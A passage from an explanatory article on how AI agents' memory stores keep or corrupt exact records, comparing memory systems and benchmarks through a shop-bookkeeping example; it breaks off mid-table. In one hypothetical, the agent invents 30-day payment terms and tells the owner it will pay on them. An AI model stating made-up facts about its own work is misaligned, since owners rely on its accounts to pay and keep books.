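# How accurately AI agents keep memories and records over long deployments

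## What agent memory consists of and what an exact record requires

A language model agent is a language model that works in a loop. It reads some text, calls a tool such as a search engine, a payment system or a file editor, reads the result, and takes the next step. Ordinary software called the harness runs the tools and controls what text the model sees. Some agents now run for weeks or months and accumulate information they have to keep, such as notes on finished work, lists of open tasks, ledgers and the user's wishes. Much of this can be approximate without harm, but an exact record is wrong if any value in it changes. Exact records usually contain amounts, identifiers, dates or quotations. Standing instructions, which are rules that apply until the user changes them (such as "delete nothing until I confirm"), are almost as sensitive to rewording.

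Suppose the owner of a small shop has an AI agent keep the books. The agent makes about 50 stock and cash entries a day, or about 18,000 a year. One of them reads "12 units at $4.80 from supplier 0417". The owner will use that entry to pay an invoice of $57.60, set a shelf price, reorder, and file taxes. If the agent gets 99.9% of its entries right, about 18 will be wrong by the end of the year, and the owner can't easily tell which ones. How far the owner can trust the books depends on how the agent's memory handles an entry after the agent first reads it.

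### The loop and the store

A model's weights normally stay fixed while it is in use, so only text carries over from one call to the next. That text has to fit in the context window, the amount a model can read at one time, measured in tokens (word fragments). *MemGPT* (Packer, Wooders and colleagues, 2023) lists the windows of common models as of January 2024. The original GPT-4 could take about 8,000 tokens, which the paper estimates at about 140 short chat messages, and GPT-4 Turbo could take 128,000 tokens, or about 2,600 messages. At one message per entry, the shop would fill GPT-4's window in under three days and GPT-4 Turbo's in under two months. Windows have grown since, but 18,000 entries at 50 tokens each come to 900,000 tokens, not counting invoices, tool results or the owner's questions.

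Context windows have limited room, and Du (2026) points out in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* that models also recall material from the middle of a long context less reliably than material near its beginning or end. The agent therefore has to save anything it will need next month in a memory store (anything outside the window that keeps information for later) and retrieve it at the right moment.

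Du writes this loop as two equations. With the second one slightly condensed, they are:

a(t) = π( x(t), R(M(t), x(t)), g(t) )

M(t+1) = U( M(t), new information )

When a delivery arrives at the shop, the input x(t) is the text of the delivery note. M(t) is the current memory store, and the reading step R fetches the parts of it that bear on the input, such as earlier prices from supplier 0417 and the owner's rule about flagging price rises. The model π takes the input, the fetched memories and the agent's current goals g(t), and produces an action a(t), here a tool call that books 12 units into stock. The tool returns a confirmation. The update step U then combines the old store with the input, the action, the tool's response and any signal of success to produce M(t+1), the store the agent will read from next time.

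Du stresses that in a well-designed system U does more than append entries: it summarizes, removes duplicates, ranks entries by importance, settles contradictions and sometimes deletes. These operations require judgments about meaning, and designers often give them to a language model. U's output is then newly generated text, and the old values in it are not guaranteed to match those in M(t). If U only appended, every older line would stay unchanged in M(t+1).

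Assume that a model call has a one-in-a-thousand chance of garbling an entry each time it writes that entry out. If the agent writes every entry once and never rewrites it, the shop ends the year with the 18 errors mentioned above. If U instead rewrites the whole ledger every night, an entry from 1 January goes through 365 rewrites and has a 0.999^365 chance, about 69%, of reaching the end of December intact. Later entries go through fewer rewrites, and about 16% of the year's entries, some 2,900, end up wrong. The error rate is invented and real errors aren't independent, but because M(t+1) depends on M(t), a bad write stays in the store and affects later decisions.

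### MemGPT and the kinds of store

Histories of agent memory usually start with MemGPT, a system by Packer and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley. It borrows from operating systems, which move data between fast memory and disk so that programs seem to have more memory than the machine contains. In MemGPT, the context window serves as the fast memory. It holds read-only instructions, a fixed-size block of notes that the model edits through function calls (the "working context"), and a queue of recent messages. MemGPT also has two databases outside the window. Recall storage stores every message, and archival storage keeps any other text the model saves there.

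When the text in the window passes a threshold, 70% in the paper's example, the software inserts a warning so that the model can save what it will need. When the window is full, the software removes a batch of messages and has a model combine them with the previous summary to make a new one. Engineers now call this step compaction. The removed messages remain in recall storage, where the model can search for them. MemGPT can therefore hold several records of one delivery: word for word in recall storage, in the model's own wording in the working context, and in condensed form in the summary. Only the record in recall storage is certain to match the original message.

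Packer and colleagues tested the design on chats of five sessions, each about a dozen messages long, followed by a question that only the earlier sessions could answer. GPT-4 answered 32.1% of the questions correctly with a summary of those sessions, and 92.5% with MemGPT, which let it search the full messages. GPT-3.5 Turbo's score rose from 38.7% to 66.9%. This is good evidence for keeping the originals, but weaker evidence about exact records, because the whole history came to around 60 messages, little more than a day's entries at the shop, and the language model that graded the answers accepted any that were consistent with the reference. The models are also old, though the design has lasted better. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes MemGPT as the foundational work in this line of research and notes that it later became the Letta platform.

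Designs since then have mostly used the same few kinds of store. The simplest is a file that the agent edits, such as a page of notes on each supplier. It needs no setup and a person can read it, but whenever the model edits the file, it may also change something it had no reason to change.

Other systems add an extraction step, in which a model turns a conversation or tool result into short statements of fact, and keep those statements in a search index. The index typically stores each statement as an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and returns the statements whose embeddings are closest to the query's. Du notes that such indexes grow easily to millions of records but lose the relations between them, because they retrieve only by similarity. Many lines in a shop's ledger are similar. For example, "twelve units at $4.80 from supplier 0417" and "twelve units at $4.90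 from supplier 0471" mean nearly the same thing, so a search for one could return the other.

A knowledge graph stores facts as links between things, such as a delivery and its supplier, product and date, and software can follow those links. A database stores quantity, price and supplier number in separate fields, and a query returns exactly the rows that meet its conditions, which is why many of the proposed remedies use databases. Someone has to design the structure of both in advance. The raw log is the unedited transcript of what the agent saw, said and did. It is the best evidence of what happened, but it is awkward to use for looking up current facts such as today's stock. Du finds that production systems usually combine several stores, and recommends that any agent that runs for more than a handful of sessions have one that preserves the raw records in full.

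Agents also keep much that people would not usually call memory. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) counts task ledgers, permissions, credentials, commitments to outsiders and audit records as part of the state that persists and shapes later actions. It classifies 435 works on the subject and finds that researchers have concentrated more on accumulating and retrieving this state than on governing it or recovering from errors in it. A shopkeeper needs governance and error recovery at least as much as accumulation and retrieval.

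### What professional record keepers require

Archivists and regulators established long ago what makes a record reliable. ISO's international standard 15489-1, *Information and documentation — Records management* (2016), defines records as information that an organization or person creates, receives and maintains as evidence and as an asset, whether for legal obligations or for business. The shop's ledger clearly fits this definition. The standard uses "agent" for whoever is responsible for making or keeping records, and a note to the definition includes software that routinely does this work, so the term also covers the shop's bookkeeper, in a sense.

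Under the standard, an authoritative record has authenticity, reliability, integrity and usability. A record is authentic if someone can prove that it is what it purports to be, that its stated author created or sent it, and that this happened at the stated time. It is reliable if people can trust it as a full and accurate account of the transaction. ISO therefore wants people with direct knowledge, or the systems that routinely conduct the transaction, to create the record at the time of the event or soon afterwards. In the United States, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Electronic Records Management* (2009), which follows the 2001 edition of the standard, defines the other two characteristics for federal agencies. Integrity means that records are "complete and unaltered", with controls such as audit trails to ensure it. Usability means that people can locate, retrieve, present and interpret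 them. The same regulation bars agencies from using backups as their recordkeeping system, so a nightly copy of an agent's notes file would not qualify as one.

Drug regulators use a more practical checklist called ALCOA. Under the US Food and Drug Administration's nonbinding guidance on good manufacturing practice, *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (2018), data should be attributable, legible, contemporaneously recorded, original or a true copy, and accurate. The British regulator MHRA's *'GXP' Data Integrity Guidance and Definitions* (2018) also lists the four words added in "ALCOA+" (complete, consistent, enduring, available), but says the expectations are the same under either name.

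MHRA defines a true copy as one that a person or a validated process has verified to contain the same information as the original, including its context and structure. A model's restatement of an invoice does not meet that definition until a person or a validated process has checked it. MHRA also warns that summary reports may leave out critical supporting data. Both MHRA and FDA require an audit trail, a time-stamped history of every creation, change and deletion, and MHRA specifies that the trail must not obscure or overwrite the original entry. FDA also wants a laboratory that throws out a test result for good reason to keep the invalid result on file with the explanation.

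By these standards, "12 units at $4.80 from supplier 0417" is not yet a record. FDA gives the example of the number 23, which is meaningless without a unit such as milligrams. The shop's entry gives the quantity, price and supplier, but not the product, date, delivery note number or who entered it. Without those details, the owner cannot match it to an invoice or distinguish it from a second, identical delivery. The missing details are the entry's provenance, the link to the source, time and author it came from.

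A shop doesn't have to meet the rules of a drug factory, and it is still unsettled whether language models may do critical work in drug factories. A draft annex to the European Union's manufacturing guide excluded them from critical applications. GMP Publishing's *Annex 22* reported that the European Medicines Agency began to reconsider after a public consultation in 2025 and scheduled an expert workshop for 30 June and 1 July 2026.

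### Four faults in one entry

Agents spoil records in a few characteristic ways. Assume that the shop's entry was correct and complete to begin with.

| Fault | What happens | What the store holds afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase drift: content changes gradually as a model restates it again and again | The line becomes "a dozen units at about $4.80 from 0417", and some rewrites later "a dozen units at just under $5 from the usual supplier" | A vaguer line that looked reasonable beside the version before it |
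| Hallucinated recall: the agent states as remembered something the records do not contain | The owner asks what the units cost, and the agent answers $4.60 | The correct line, untouched |
| Silent overwrite: a correct value disappears without an error message or a kept copy | The agent enters a later delivery at $5.10 in the same place | $5.10 only |
| Omission: a fact or change that belongs in the records never gets there | The delivery arrives and the agent makes no entry | Nothing |

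The owner would have to check a different source to catch each of these errors. Comparing the agent's answer with the store exposes a hallucinated recall at once. That comparison can't catch a silent overwrite, because the answer and the store match and both are wrong about the earlier delivery. The owner would need an older copy of the store or the paper invoice. An omission leaves no line to inspect, so the owner can find it only by checking something outside the store, such as the delivery note or a count of the shelves. Missed changes are also omissions. If the supplier raises the price to $5.10 and the agent fails to note it, the price list still shows the old price of $4.80.

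Drift and overwriting are less distinct than they appear in the table. A single rewrite that turns $4.80 into $4.08 and discards the old text is a silent overwrite, while drift builds up over several rewrites, each of which can look correct. Copying errors at the first entry, such as writing 21 for 12, don't fit any of the four categories. Human clerks make them too, and the MHRA expects a second person or a validated system to verify any manual transcription.

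### Exact fidelity and gist

A record keeps exact fidelity if every value in it survives, even if the layout changes. An entry rewritten as "supplier 0417, 12 × $4.80" is as good as the original. Shortening the first part to "supplier 417" makes the record inexact, because the leading zero belongs to the identifier and a search for 0417 may no longer find the entry. Gist fidelity is a looser standard, which requires only that readers of the new version would reach the same general conclusions as readers of the old one. "Supplier 0417 charges just under $5" meets this standard. It is enough for deciding whom to call for a quote, but an owner who uses it to pay the invoice at $5 a unit sends $60.00 instead of the $57.60 due.

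The gist is often enough. Du gives the example of a user who corrects an agent's date format on three separate days. The agent reduces this to a preference for day before month, and nobody needs the dates of the corrections. The gist is also enough for lessons from past work, background on a customer, the owner's taste in reports, and rough notes that only help the agent find an exact entry, provided that entry still exists. Exact details are needed when changing them would change what somebody does. Du contrasts a recipe recommender with a medical triage agent, for which one missing allergy could be fatal. Standing instructions usually need their exact wording too. If an agent summarizes "delete nothing until I confirm" as "be careful with deletions", it could follow the summary and still delete a file without confirmation.

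Common ways of scoring memory don't separate the two standards well. Packer and colleagues used a model judge and ROUGE-L, which measures how many of the reference answer's words appear in the agent's answer in the same order. If the reference is "12 units at $4.80 from supplier 0417" and the agent gives the price as $4.08 but gets the rest right, six of the seven words match and the answer scores about 0.86 despite the wrong price. Ding and colleagues describe the same problem across a whole memory store. When a model consolidates stored experience by rewriting it into general notes, it can delete the one identifier or date that a later action needs and leave a summary that still scores well on overall recall.

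## Writing new entries from conversations and tool results

An entry can be wrong from the moment an agent writes it. Suppose that on 3 March the shop owner types, "Supplier 0417 came this morning. 12 blue mugs at $4.80, delivery note 2231, two chipped." The agent replies that it has booked the mugs into stock and will pay the $57.60 in 30 days, as supplier 0417 allows. The agent made up the 30-day terms, but the owner is busy with a customer and doesn't correct it. Software then has to decide which parts of this exchange go into the memory store.

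### An extraction pipeline, step by step

Many memory systems leave that decision to a model. One of the best known is Mem0, an open-source memory layer for agents, described in *Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025). When a new pair of messages arrives, usually one from the user and the agent's reply, the software builds a prompt from the pair, the ten messages before it and a summary of the whole conversation. A separate process refreshes the summary from time to time. A model (GPT-4o-mini in the paper) then picks out the important facts in the new pair. The summary and earlier messages only provide context, so that the model can tell, for example, which supplier the owner means by "they".

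The model returns a list of short statements, such as "Supplier 0417 delivered 12 blue mugs at $4.80". In the published design, a second call compares each statement with the ten most similar ones in the store and decides whether to add it or change an old entry. In April 2026 Mem0 switched to a single call that only adds entries. Both versions save each statement with its embedding. A model that answers a question months later reads these statements, not the original messages.

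What the model records depends a lot on what it considers salient, and the owner can influence that. Mem0's *Introduction to Custom Fact Extraction Prompt* gives a sample instruction that limits the model to customer support information, order details and user information. In its examples, the model returns an empty list for "Hi." and for a remark about the weather. Mem0's *Custom instructions*, the current version of the feature, warns that broad prompts let in unrelated facts. The shop's prompt could ask for product, quantity, unit price, supplier number, date and delivery note. The message pair mentions two chipped mugs and 30 days, and the model would still have to judge whether the mugs deserve an entry and whether the 30 days are a fact about the supplier.

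The alternative is to keep the text verbatim. Software cuts the conversation into pieces, computes an embedding for each and stores the pieces unchanged. No model writes anything until somebody asks a question. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026) compares the two approaches in the reference answer to a question it uses to test other memory systems. According to that answer, systems that extract and update write hallucinated facts permanently, while verbatim stores such as MemMachine extract only at reading time, so errors do not compound in the store. A verbatim store would also keep the invented payment terms, but as part of a conversation in which the agent stated them to the owner, who never confirmed them. A system can also store both the extracted statements and the original text, with a link from each statement to the lines it came from.

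Tool results need less interpretation than conversations. If the stock system returns a confirmation with separate fields for quantity and price, the harness can save those fields as they are. The risk of error returns when a model restates the result in its own note.

### How HaluMem scores each step

In most tests of agent memory, the system answers questions at the end of a long conversation. When an answer is wrong, the tester can't tell whether the system never stored the fact, failed to update it, or had the correct fact but still answered badly. The *HaluMem* benchmark (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) scores extraction, updating and question answering separately.

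Chen and colleagues invented 20 users. Each has a profile, a career with promotions and setbacks, and six to eight preferences that change over the years. Language models turned these lives into conversations with an AI assistant and annotated them with 14,948 memory points, the facts that a memory system should handle. About 9,100 describe the user, 4,550 describe events and 1,280 describe relationships. The annotations include 3,122 updates, and the dataset also has 3,467 questions. The medium set has about 160,000 tokens of conversation per user. The long set adds general-knowledge and mathematics questions to reach about a million tokens, but the facts to be remembered are the same.

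They also planted 2,648 distractors, such as the 30-day payment terms. A distractor is a false statement, similar to a true one, that the assistant makes in passing and the user doesn't confirm.

The benchmark feeds each user's sessions to the memory system in order. After each session it fetches what the system stored and compares that with the annotations. Three formulas matter most for new entries:

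recall = N(correct) / N(should)

accuracy = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

false memory resistance = N(ignored) / N(distractors)

N(should) is the number of points the system should have extracted, and N(correct) is the number it extracted correctly. In the second formula, n is the number of entries the system stored, and each entry's score s is 1 if the conversation supports everything in it, 0.5 if it supports only part, and 0 if it supports nothing. A weighted version of recall also gives half credit for partly extracted points and counts important points more heavily. The benchmark also reports the shares of updates and of questions that the system got right, got wrong and left out.

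Here is how entries from the conversation about the mugs would fare.

| What the store holds | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "On 3 March supplier 0417 delivered 12 blue mugs at $4.80, delivery note 2231" | Right | The owner said all of it |
| "Supplier 0417 delivered blue mugs at $4.80" | Partial | Everything in it is true, but the quantity, date and delivery note are missing |
| "Supplier 0417 delivered 12 blue mugs at $4.08" | Partial | The price is wrong and the rest is right |
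| "Supplier 0417 allows 30 days to pay" | False | Only the agent said so |
| Nothing about the chipped mugs | Omission | The owner loses the chance to claim back $9.60 |

The second entry gets full marks for accuracy, which is scored only on what an entry contains. The missing quantity lowers only its recall. The false entry about payment terms could also score well on accuracy, because the scoring instructions allow anything stated in the dialogue, and the agent did state the terms there. That is a good reason to report resistance separately.

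### What the tested systems stored

Chen and colleagues tested MemOS, Supermemory, Memobase, Zep and two versions of Mem0. Zep offers no way to list what it stored from a session, so it has no extraction scores. The table leaves out Mem0's graph version, which did about as well as the ordinary one.

| System | Set | Entries stored | Recall | Accuracy | False memory resistance | Updates correct | Answers correct |
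|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | medium | 16,291 | 43% | 61% | 57% | 26% | 53% |
| | long | 2,433 | 3% | 46% | 88% | 1% | 28% |
| MemOS | medium | 71,793 | 74% | 60% | 45% | 62% | 67% |
| | long | 99,462 | 82% | 44% | 29% | 65% | 64% |
| Supermemory | medium | 22,551 | 42% | 61% | 52% | 16% | 54% |
| | long | 77,134 | 53% | 30% | 37% | 17% | 54% |
| Memobase | medium | 17,081 | 15% | 32% | 81% | 5% | 35% |
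| | long | 11,795 | 6% | 26% | 85% | 4% | 34% |
| Zep | medium | – | – | – | – | 47% | 55% |
| | long | – | – | – | – | 37% | 50% |

Mem0's weighted recall on the medium set was 65%, while its plain recall was 43%. Chen and colleagues take such gaps as a sign that systems capture the important points first. Half credit for partly recorded points could explain the gap just as well. If all points had the same weight, the two figures would mean that Mem0 partly recorded another 44% of them. That is a decent result for a personal assistant but not for a ledger, where a partly recorded delivery is of no use.

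Extraction mostly determines the updating scores. Mem0 missed 74% of the updates on the medium set and got fewer than 1% wrong. Chen and colleagues warn against treating the low error rate as a strength, because a system can't revise a fact it never stored, so few updates reached the revision stage. Poor extraction also hurts question answering, and every system answered fewer than 70% of the questions correctly. Mem0 still answered 28% correctly on the long set with a nearly empty store. This may be partly because 828 of the questions are about things the conversations never mention, and a system with nothing stored will correctly answer that the information is unavailable.

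Chen and colleagues conclude from Mem0's fall from 43% to 3% that memory systems need to get better at handling irrelevant material. But the size of the fall is odd, because in the published design the extraction model receives only a summary, ten earlier messages and the new pair, so a thousand unrelated exchanges elsewhere in the conversation shouldn't matter that much. Mem0 also took only a quarter as long to process the long set as the medium one, although the long set has more text. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the smaller number of memories it handled, but a fault in the run could also explain it. A second run should confirm the 3% before anyone treats it as typical.

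### Why fuller stores hold more falsehoods

MemOS found the most true facts and had the lowest resistance to false ones, on both sets. Distractors resemble real facts, so a system that stores almost anything resembling a fact will store most of both. Kang, Li and colleagues later pushed this further with an extraction model trained for the job. Kang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MemReader*, report 97% recall on the medium set and 19% false memory resistance, so their system let in about four of every five distractors. (Their table marks that column "lower is better", which contradicts HaluMem's definition.)

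Distractors are only part of the problem. Chen and colleagues report 60% accuracy for everything MemOS stored and 86% for the entries that match a reference point. If both percentages are plain averages over the published counts, the 26,600 surplus entries, which match no reference point, are only about 14% accurate. The same calculation for Mem0 gives 5,700 surplus entries, also about 14% accurate. MemOS's surplus was therefore no less accurate than Mem0's, but it was nearly five times as large.

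Storing little isn't a solution either. An empty store would score 100% on resistance, and Mem0's 88% on the long set comes from a nearly empty store. On the medium set, Mem0 extracted 43% of the true points correctly and also stored 43% of the distractors. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since a true point probably has to be complete to count, but they give little evidence that Mem0 can tell true points from distractors.

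False entries cause errors later, when somebody asks about them. *MemGuard* (Ha, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined errors on LoCoMo, another benchmark of long conversations. It traced 97.7% of the cases in which the system answered without enough evidence in the conversation to the writing step. If the owner asks in April when payment for the mugs is due, the correct response is that nobody has recorded any terms, but a system that has stored the invented terms will give a date.

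A better filter can improve both recall and resistance. *Accurate and Efficient Long-Term Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) presents MOSAIC, a system that rates its confidence in each extracted value and asks the user about doubtful ones before storing them. It reached 84% recall and 70% resistance on the medium set, better than MemOS on both, but its resistance fell to 36% on the long set.

### How much weight the scores can bear

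GPT-4o did all of HaluMem's scoring. *Does Memory Need Graphs?* (2026) notes this and bases its own comparisons mainly on a different benchmark, partly because that benchmark lists the sessions that contain each answer. HaluMem's instructions to GPT-4o also vary in strictness. An extracted memory with a partly wrong date or name still gets half credit, but an updated memory must match dates, values and proper nouns exactly.

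HaluMem's reference data also contain errors. Eight annotators checked 700 sessions of the medium set and found 95.7% of the content correct. That is good for synthetic data, but an error rate of 4.3% would make about 770 of the shop's 18,000 yearly entries wrong. The errors also limit what the benchmark can measure. It can identify a system that loses half of the information it receives, but it can't distinguish a system that gets one entry in a hundred wrong from one that gets one in a thousand wrong, and that difference would matter a great deal to the owner.

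HaluMem also has a conflict of interest. Several employees of MemTensor, the Shanghai company that develops MemOS, co-wrote the paper, and MemOS scored highest on recall, updates and answers. The results don't all favor MemOS, since they also show that it resists distractors poorly, but an outside group should still rerun the original comparison. The later papers don't do this, because each tests its own new system and compares it with the figures that Chen and colleagues published for the older ones.

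Those new systems mostly score higher, but their results are hard to compare. Ha and colleagues report 90% recall and 90% accuracy for MemGuard, which sorts facts by type and checks the conversation a second time for anything it missed. They don't report false memory resistance. They used GPT-4.1 as the judge, and accuracy dropped to 75% in an extra run with GPT-4o on a fifth of the data. MOSAIC's results on the long set combine two separate runs. The reported recall is 91% from only 4,163 entries that match reference points, so each entry would have to cover several points. *TRUSTMEM* (2026) reports 57% recall on the medium set.

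Better extraction hasn't reliably led to better answers. Kang and colleagues, most of whom also work at MemTensor, achieved 97% recall but got 57% of the answers right. MemGuard got 60%, also below MemOS's 67%. Kang and colleagues suggest that the search method and the answering model may be responsible. In both papers, smaller models than GPT-4o wrote the answers. The extra falsehoods may also contribute, though neither paper tests that.

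### Extracted facts or the original text

Extraction also loses details that may turn out to be needed later. *Rethinking How to Remember* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured this on LoCoMo by removing common function words from the reference answers and counting how many of the remaining words appeared in the dialogue and how many in the facts extracted from it. The extracted facts were missing 14.5% more of these words than the dialogue was. The count is crude, since it treats a synonym as a loss and a word in an unrelated fact as a success. But one of the lost words was "trans", and losing it changed the meaning of the original sentence.

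Plain search over raw text can still do worse. Sun and colleagues found that, with GPT-4.1-mini, it scored 25.6 on F1, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer, while Mem0 scored 35.8. Each method gave the model about 1,100 tokens per question. Raw chat is full of greetings and repetition, so fewer useful facts fit into the same space, and a search for one keyword returns every sentence that mentions something similar.

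An experiment at Nanjing University gave the opposite result. In *Beyond Static Summarization*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran a simple search over raw conversations and over facts extracted from them in one pass. Extraction shrank the memory from 157,000 tokens to about 12,800, but the share of correct answers fell from 74% to 51%. The two studies scored answers differently and extracted different things, so they don't settle which method is better in general. In both, though, a single pass dropped details from the original. To address this, Yang and colleagues built a system that extracts events and details separately and checks each entry against the conversation turn it came from. It reached 81% recall and 63% correct answers on HaluMem's medium set.

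Sun and colleagues' system, TriMem, keeps both the extracted facts and the original dialogue. It reads the conversation in overlapping windows of 40 turns. For each fact, the model writes a full restatement and records the time, the people involved and the identifiers of the source lines. The software searches the facts, because they are easier to match, then uses the identifiers to give the original lines to the answering model. TriMem also builds a profile of each person. Removing the raw dialogue lowered the complete system's F1 score from 54.3 to 49.0 with GPT-4.1-mini, and from 57.0 to 43.8 with the smaller GPT-5-nano. Larger windows did more harm than good, because the extractor began to skip minor facts or merge several into one, despite an instruction in its prompt not to merge them.

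This arrangement makes sense for a shop, where a year of short messages takes up almost no disk space. A loose entry such as "0417 delivered mugs in March" would be enough to find the owner's message, which has the 12, the $4.80, the delivery note and the chipped mugs. The entry about payment terms would lead back to the agent's own reply, where a careful reader could see that the owner never mentioned any terms. However, the links have to be correct, and in TriMem a model writes the links as well as the entries.

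### Copying numbers

When a model writes "0417" into an entry, it generates the characters as it would any other text. They usually match the source, but the model may write 0471 or 417 instead, or a number that belongs to something else in the source, such as the price of the next product on the delivery note. Ordinary code can catch the first two errors by checking that each number in the entry also occurs in the source, but the misplaced price would pass that check.

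HaluMem doesn't score these errors separately. A wrong digit lowers the same scores as a missing date or a vague phrase. Its users also mostly talk about their careers, health and tastes, which rarely involve long identifiers. The owner therefore can't use its recall figures to estimate how often supplier numbers will be wrong.

If the agent gets 99.9% of values right, rather than 99.9% of whole entries, the shop's 18 wrong entries a year become about 108. A complete entry has at least six values, and if errors are independent, all six are right in only 0.999^6, or 99.4%, of entries. The owner can measure the real rate by having the agent enter old delivery notes whose correct values are already known. Even if the agent enters 1,000 of them without a mistake, the owner can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 0.3% of entries will be wrong, which still allows for 54 a year.

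Perfect copying would also preserve any mistake in the source. The MOSAIC paper tested whether memory systems detect such mistakes by planting 50 errors in guidelines on high blood pressure, 14 of them numerical, such as a wrong dose. Of the six existing systems tested, four caught none of the wrong numbers and two caught one each. MOSAIC's own system, which compares new values with related ones in its store, caught nine. Many of the numbers it missed looked plausible. The test was small and covered a single field, and MOSAIC ran on a newer model than the others. But a supplier's typing error, such as $4.08 for $4.80 on a delivery note, also looks plausible, and an agent that copies it faithfully will put a wrong price in the books.

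## Updating entries without losing the old value

On 7 April supplier 0417 delivers another 12 blue mugs, this time at $5.10. The shop's memory store already has an entry with the March price of $4.80. The agent should now use $5.10 to set shelf prices and plan orders, but the owner still needs the $4.80 to check the March invoice and work out the year's profit. A good update therefore records $5.10 as the current price and keeps $4.80 as the March price.

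### When a model may replace and delete

In the version of Mem0 that Chhikara and colleagues published in 2025, a model compares each new statement with the ten most similar entries and then chooses one of four operations. It adds the statement if no entry means the same, updates an entry if the statement adds information to it, deletes an entry that the statement contradicts, or changes nothing.

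In the paper's pseudocode, an update replaces the old entry with the new statement if the new one contains more information. A deletion removes the contradicted entry and adds nothing. Suppose the memory holds "Supplier 0417 delivered 12 blue mugs at $4.80 on 3 March, delivery note 2231", and the new statement is "Supplier 0417 charges $5.10 for blue mugs". If the model classifies this as a contradiction, the pseudocode, taken literally, leaves the shop with neither price. The real software may add the new price in a separate step, but the record of the March delivery is lost either way. That record should have been kept, because the supplier could have charged $4.80 in March and $5.10 later.

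A wrong match can make the model delete an entry about something else. Say the new statement is "Supplier 0471 charges $4.90 for blue mugs", and the search returns the entry for supplier 0417 because the two texts are nearly identical. If the model mistakes the two suppliers for one, it deletes 0417's correct price. The database reports success because the command was valid, and the next search for 0417's price returns nothing or 0471's price.

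Each new entry puts up to ten old ones at risk in this way, so the shop's 18,000 entries a year lead to up to 180,000 comparisons. If the model wrongly deleted an entry in one of every 10,000 comparisons (an invented rate), the shop would lose up to 18 correct entries a year, and it would still have the entries that were wrong from the start. HaluMem's results can't be used to estimate the real rate, because few of Mem0's updates reached this step.

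Mem0's developers have since abandoned the design. Mem0's *Introducing The Token-Efficient Memory Algorithm* (2026) reports that overwrites sometimes erased key information and deletes sometimes removed facts that mattered later. Mem0 now only adds entries, so it keeps the old price alongside the new one. After the change, its score on questions about changed facts in LongMemEval, a benchmark of long conversations with an assistant, rose from 79.5 to 93.6. The same release also changed the search method, so the gain can't be attributed entirely to keeping old entries.

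When the store holds both prices, the system still has to pick the right one. Mem0's migration guide for customers leaves this to the search ranking, which should put current information higher, but the ranking often isn't enough. On BEAM, a benchmark with histories of up to ten million tokens, Mem0 reports scores for resolving contradictions of 35.7 at one million tokens, the lowest of ten categories, and 32.5 at ten million.

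Other systems still overwrite. In *Agent Zero Memory*, Zhu and Wu (2026) compare eleven memory systems, including their own, and classify four as overwriting, deleting or merging old values. The four include Memobase and an older version of Mem0. Memobase also deletes the original messages after processing them, so nobody can reconstruct a value it replaced by mistake.

### When a price was true and when the shop recorded it

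The alternative is to keep the old entry and mark it as superseded. A "current" or "old" label is enough until somebody corrects a mistake about the past. On 20 April supplier 0417 writes that the $5.10 was a billing error and that the price since 7 April should have been $4.95. With these labels, $4.80 and $5.10 would both be "old", although the shop did owe $4.80 in March and never owed $5.10.

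Bitemporal storage solves this by giving each entry two periods. Valid time is when the fact was true in the world, and system time is when the entry was the store's best information. The mug price then takes four rows.

| Price | True from | True until | Entered | Replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4.80 | 3 March | open | 3 March | 7 April |
| $4.80 | 3 March | 7 April | 7 April | – |
| $5.10 | 7 April | open | 7 April | 20 April |
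| $4.95 | 7 April | open | 20 April | – |

No row is deleted. To find today's price, the software searches the rows that haven't been replaced for the one whose valid time includes today, which gives $4.95. The same search for 20 March gives $4.80. The owner can also check what price was on the books on 10 April, before the correction. For that, the software searches only the rows that had been entered and not yet replaced by that date, which gives $5.10. This explains why the owner paid $61.20 for the April mugs that day and can now claim back $1.80.

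*Zep* (Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues, 2025) brought this idea to agent memory with a knowledge graph that stores four dates with each fact, corresponding to the four date columns above. A model compares a new fact with related ones. If it finds that two facts contradict each other and overlap in time, the software sets the old fact's end date to the new fact's start date. Under that rule, the $5.10 price would end on 7 April, the day it began, so the graph would correctly show that it never applied. Zep also keeps the original messages and links them to the facts in both directions.

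Zep still relies on a model to detect contradictions, and it always treats the information that arrived last as current. If the owner forwards an old email quoting $4.80 and the model misreads it as a new offer, Zep will put an end date on the correct price of $4.95. But the row and its source remain, so the owner can find the mistake and reverse it. Updates may also take time to appear. Chhikara and colleagues, who develop a competing product, found that searches made right after adding memories to Zep often failed but worked considerably better several hours later. In the meantime, an agent could order at the old price.

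*TOKI* (Wang, 2026) sets out more precisely what counts as a conflict and how a system may settle it. It stores each fact as a subject, a predicate and an object, such as "supplier 0417", "price of blue mugs" and "$4.95". Two facts contradict each other if they have the same subject and predicate, different objects, and overlapping valid times. Because the subjects must match, facts about suppliers 0417 and 0471 can't conflict as long as the model copied both numbers correctly.

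TOKI has four operators for settling a conflict. Suppose a delivery note gives the price as $4.95 and an email from the supplier gives $5.10 for the same day. Last-writer-wins keeps whichever price arrived later. Evidence-weighted merge keeps the price with the higher confidence score. Await-confirmation waits for an outside decision, here the owner's. Per-rule policy consults a table of rules, where the owner might have ranked delivery notes above emails. That rule would settle most price conflicts without interrupting anyone, and the agent could ask about the rest. All four operators store the winner as the current row and the loser in an audit row, which ordinary searches skip.

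Wang also addresses a problem that older database theory didn't have to consider, which is that a model judging the same conflict twice may pick a different winner. Wang proves, within a formal model of such systems, that reproducing past decisions requires a log of each verdict together with the prompt, model and settings behind it. In an audit of eight systems, every existing memory system that let a model judge conflicts while writing was open to at least one of three faults: changed verdicts, confidence scores corrupted by simultaneous revisions, or permanent loss of the old fact. TOKI ensures that the losing price remains recoverable, but it doesn't ensure that the winning price is correct.

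### Stale answers after an update

*Supersede* (Patel, 2026) measured how well agents keep up with changing facts when they maintain their own notes. The test uses 78 questions from LongMemEval about facts that change over a user's conversations, such as where a friend lives. In one condition, the model sees all the relevant conversations, about two per question, when it answers. In the other, it reads the conversations one at a time, rewrites its notes (at most 300 characters) after each, and answers from the notes alone.

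| Model | Correct with conversations in view | Correct with own notes only |
|---|---|---|
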